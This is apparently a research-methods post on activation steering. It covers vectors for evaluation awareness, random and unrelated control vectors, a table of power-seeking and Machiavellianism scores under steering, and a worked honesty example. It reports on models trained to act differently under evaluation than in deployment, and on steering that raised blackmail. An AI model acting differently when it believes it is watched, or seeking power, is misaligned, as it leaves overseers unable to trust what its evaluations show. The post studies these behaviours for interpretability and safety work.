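Adding and subtracting the shelf vector had opposite effects, which suggests that it has a component along something that matters in this scenario. A general disturbance would probably have pushed the model the same way in both cases. A vector from a single pair of sentences contains many accidental differences, and a large push at every layer could make a small overlap important. One could test this by measuring the shelf vector's cosine with the evaluation vector at each layer, then removing the shared part and steering again.

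Researchers use unrelated vectors as controls to test whether an effect depends on the meaning of the steering vector, and here a control clearly showed that it might not. Smith concludes that developers should rely less on unrelated vectors as a baseline, which seems the wrong lesson. It is better to use many of them and report where the real vector falls among them. Smith also reports that the UK team still thinks Anthropic's experiments are probably revealing real changes in behaviour under evaluation.

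Some independent evidence supports the view that the vectors affect evaluation awareness, though they may affect other things too. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes a tool that translates a model's activations into written explanations. When researchers steered Claude Opus 4.6 toward or away from evaluation awareness, the awareness measured with this tool shifted as predicted.

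### Why a successful steer is not enough

A steering vector can produce the intended behaviour because it contains the concept, because it contains something that leads to the same behaviour, or because the model responds to almost any large push. Other directions may also work equally well, through the null space or through convergence in later layers.A vector can also mix parts with different effects, which may be hard to notice. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector for Qwen3.6-27B built from pairs in which either software or a human grades the answers. A commenter on the post repeated the experiment with separate vectors for the evaluator and for the grading criterion, plus a random control:

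| Vector | Agreeableness | Machiavellianism | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 34 | 19 |
| Original | 62 | 34 | 33 |
| Evaluator only | 68 | 44 | 42 |
| Criterion only | 70 | 27 | 13 |
| Random | 78 | 31 | 24 |

The original vector has a larger effect on power-seeking than the random control, so it passes the usual test. But the two narrower vectors move that score in opposite directions. On Machiavellianism, the original vector has no effect, while the narrower vectors move the score by 10 and −7 points. If the original vector is roughly a mixture of the two, their effects may cancel. The commenter described the work as rushed, and the random vector moved some scores by several points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

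More convincing evidence comes from a model whose correct behaviour is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, 2026) describes a model trained to write Python type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program uses) more often in evaluations than in deployment. A steering vector built from the model as it was before this training made the trained model behave in evaluations as it would when deployed.

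This test has a definite right answer. A rise in blackmail is harder to interpret, because steering could have either revealed the tendency or created it. The vector worked in this test for one deliberately trained habit, but there may be other directions for evaluation awareness, and the vector may work less well for habits that arise in ordinary training.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has 200 contrastive pairs for honesty and wants to steer with the first principal component of the pair differences, without subtracting their mean. She splits the pairs into two halves of 100, computes the component for each half, and uses the labels to choose its sign. The two components have a cosine similarity of 0.4.

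She repeats the split, and the cosine is sometimes near 0 and sometimes near 1. She then looks at the eigenvalues from all 200 pairs, which are 1.00, 0.92, 0.05 and then smaller ones. Even if the first two eigenvalues were truly equal, they would typically differ by about 0.17 in a sample like this, so the observed gap of 0.08 is no evidence of a single leading direction. The next gap, 0.87, is much larger, so she compares the planes spanned by the first two eigenvectors.

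In the original split, the cosines between the two directions from each half are:

| | First direction, half B | Second direction, half B |
|---|---|---|
| First direction, half A | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Second direction, half A | −0.90 | 0.40 |

The squares add up to 1.94, so g = 1.94/2 = 0.97. The data therefore determine the plane well but not a direction in it. Averaging the two first components would just give another arbitrary direction in the same plane.

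Instead, she computes the difference of means in each half. Suppose the two vectors have a cosine of 0.9, and about 90% of the squared length of the full mean difference lies in the plane. She projects the full mean difference onto the plane, rescales it to length 1 to get u, and takes w as the direction perpendicular to u within the plane. If most of the mean difference had been outside the plane, the principal components would mainly describe some other variation among the pairs, and she should have dropped them.

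She now steers along u, −u, w and −w at equal strength, together with 20 random vectors and 20 from unrelated contrastive pairs. On new prompts, she rates honesty, admissions of uncertainty, length, topic, refusals and accuracy. If u beats the controls on honesty, what she does next depends on w:

| Effect of steering along w | Next step |
|---|---|
| Changes another part of what she means by honesty, such as admitting uncertainty | Keep both directions and choose the mixture by testing it |
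| Has no more effect than the controls on anything she measures | Steer along u and leave w out |
| Changes something unwanted, such as length | Steer along u, and check that honesty holds up without w |

If steering along w and steering along −w both raise honesty, the effect may be a general response to disturbance, and the researcher should repeat the test at a lower strength. Both halves of her data came from the same kind of prompt, so she should also rebuild the plane from pairs with different wording before relying on it.
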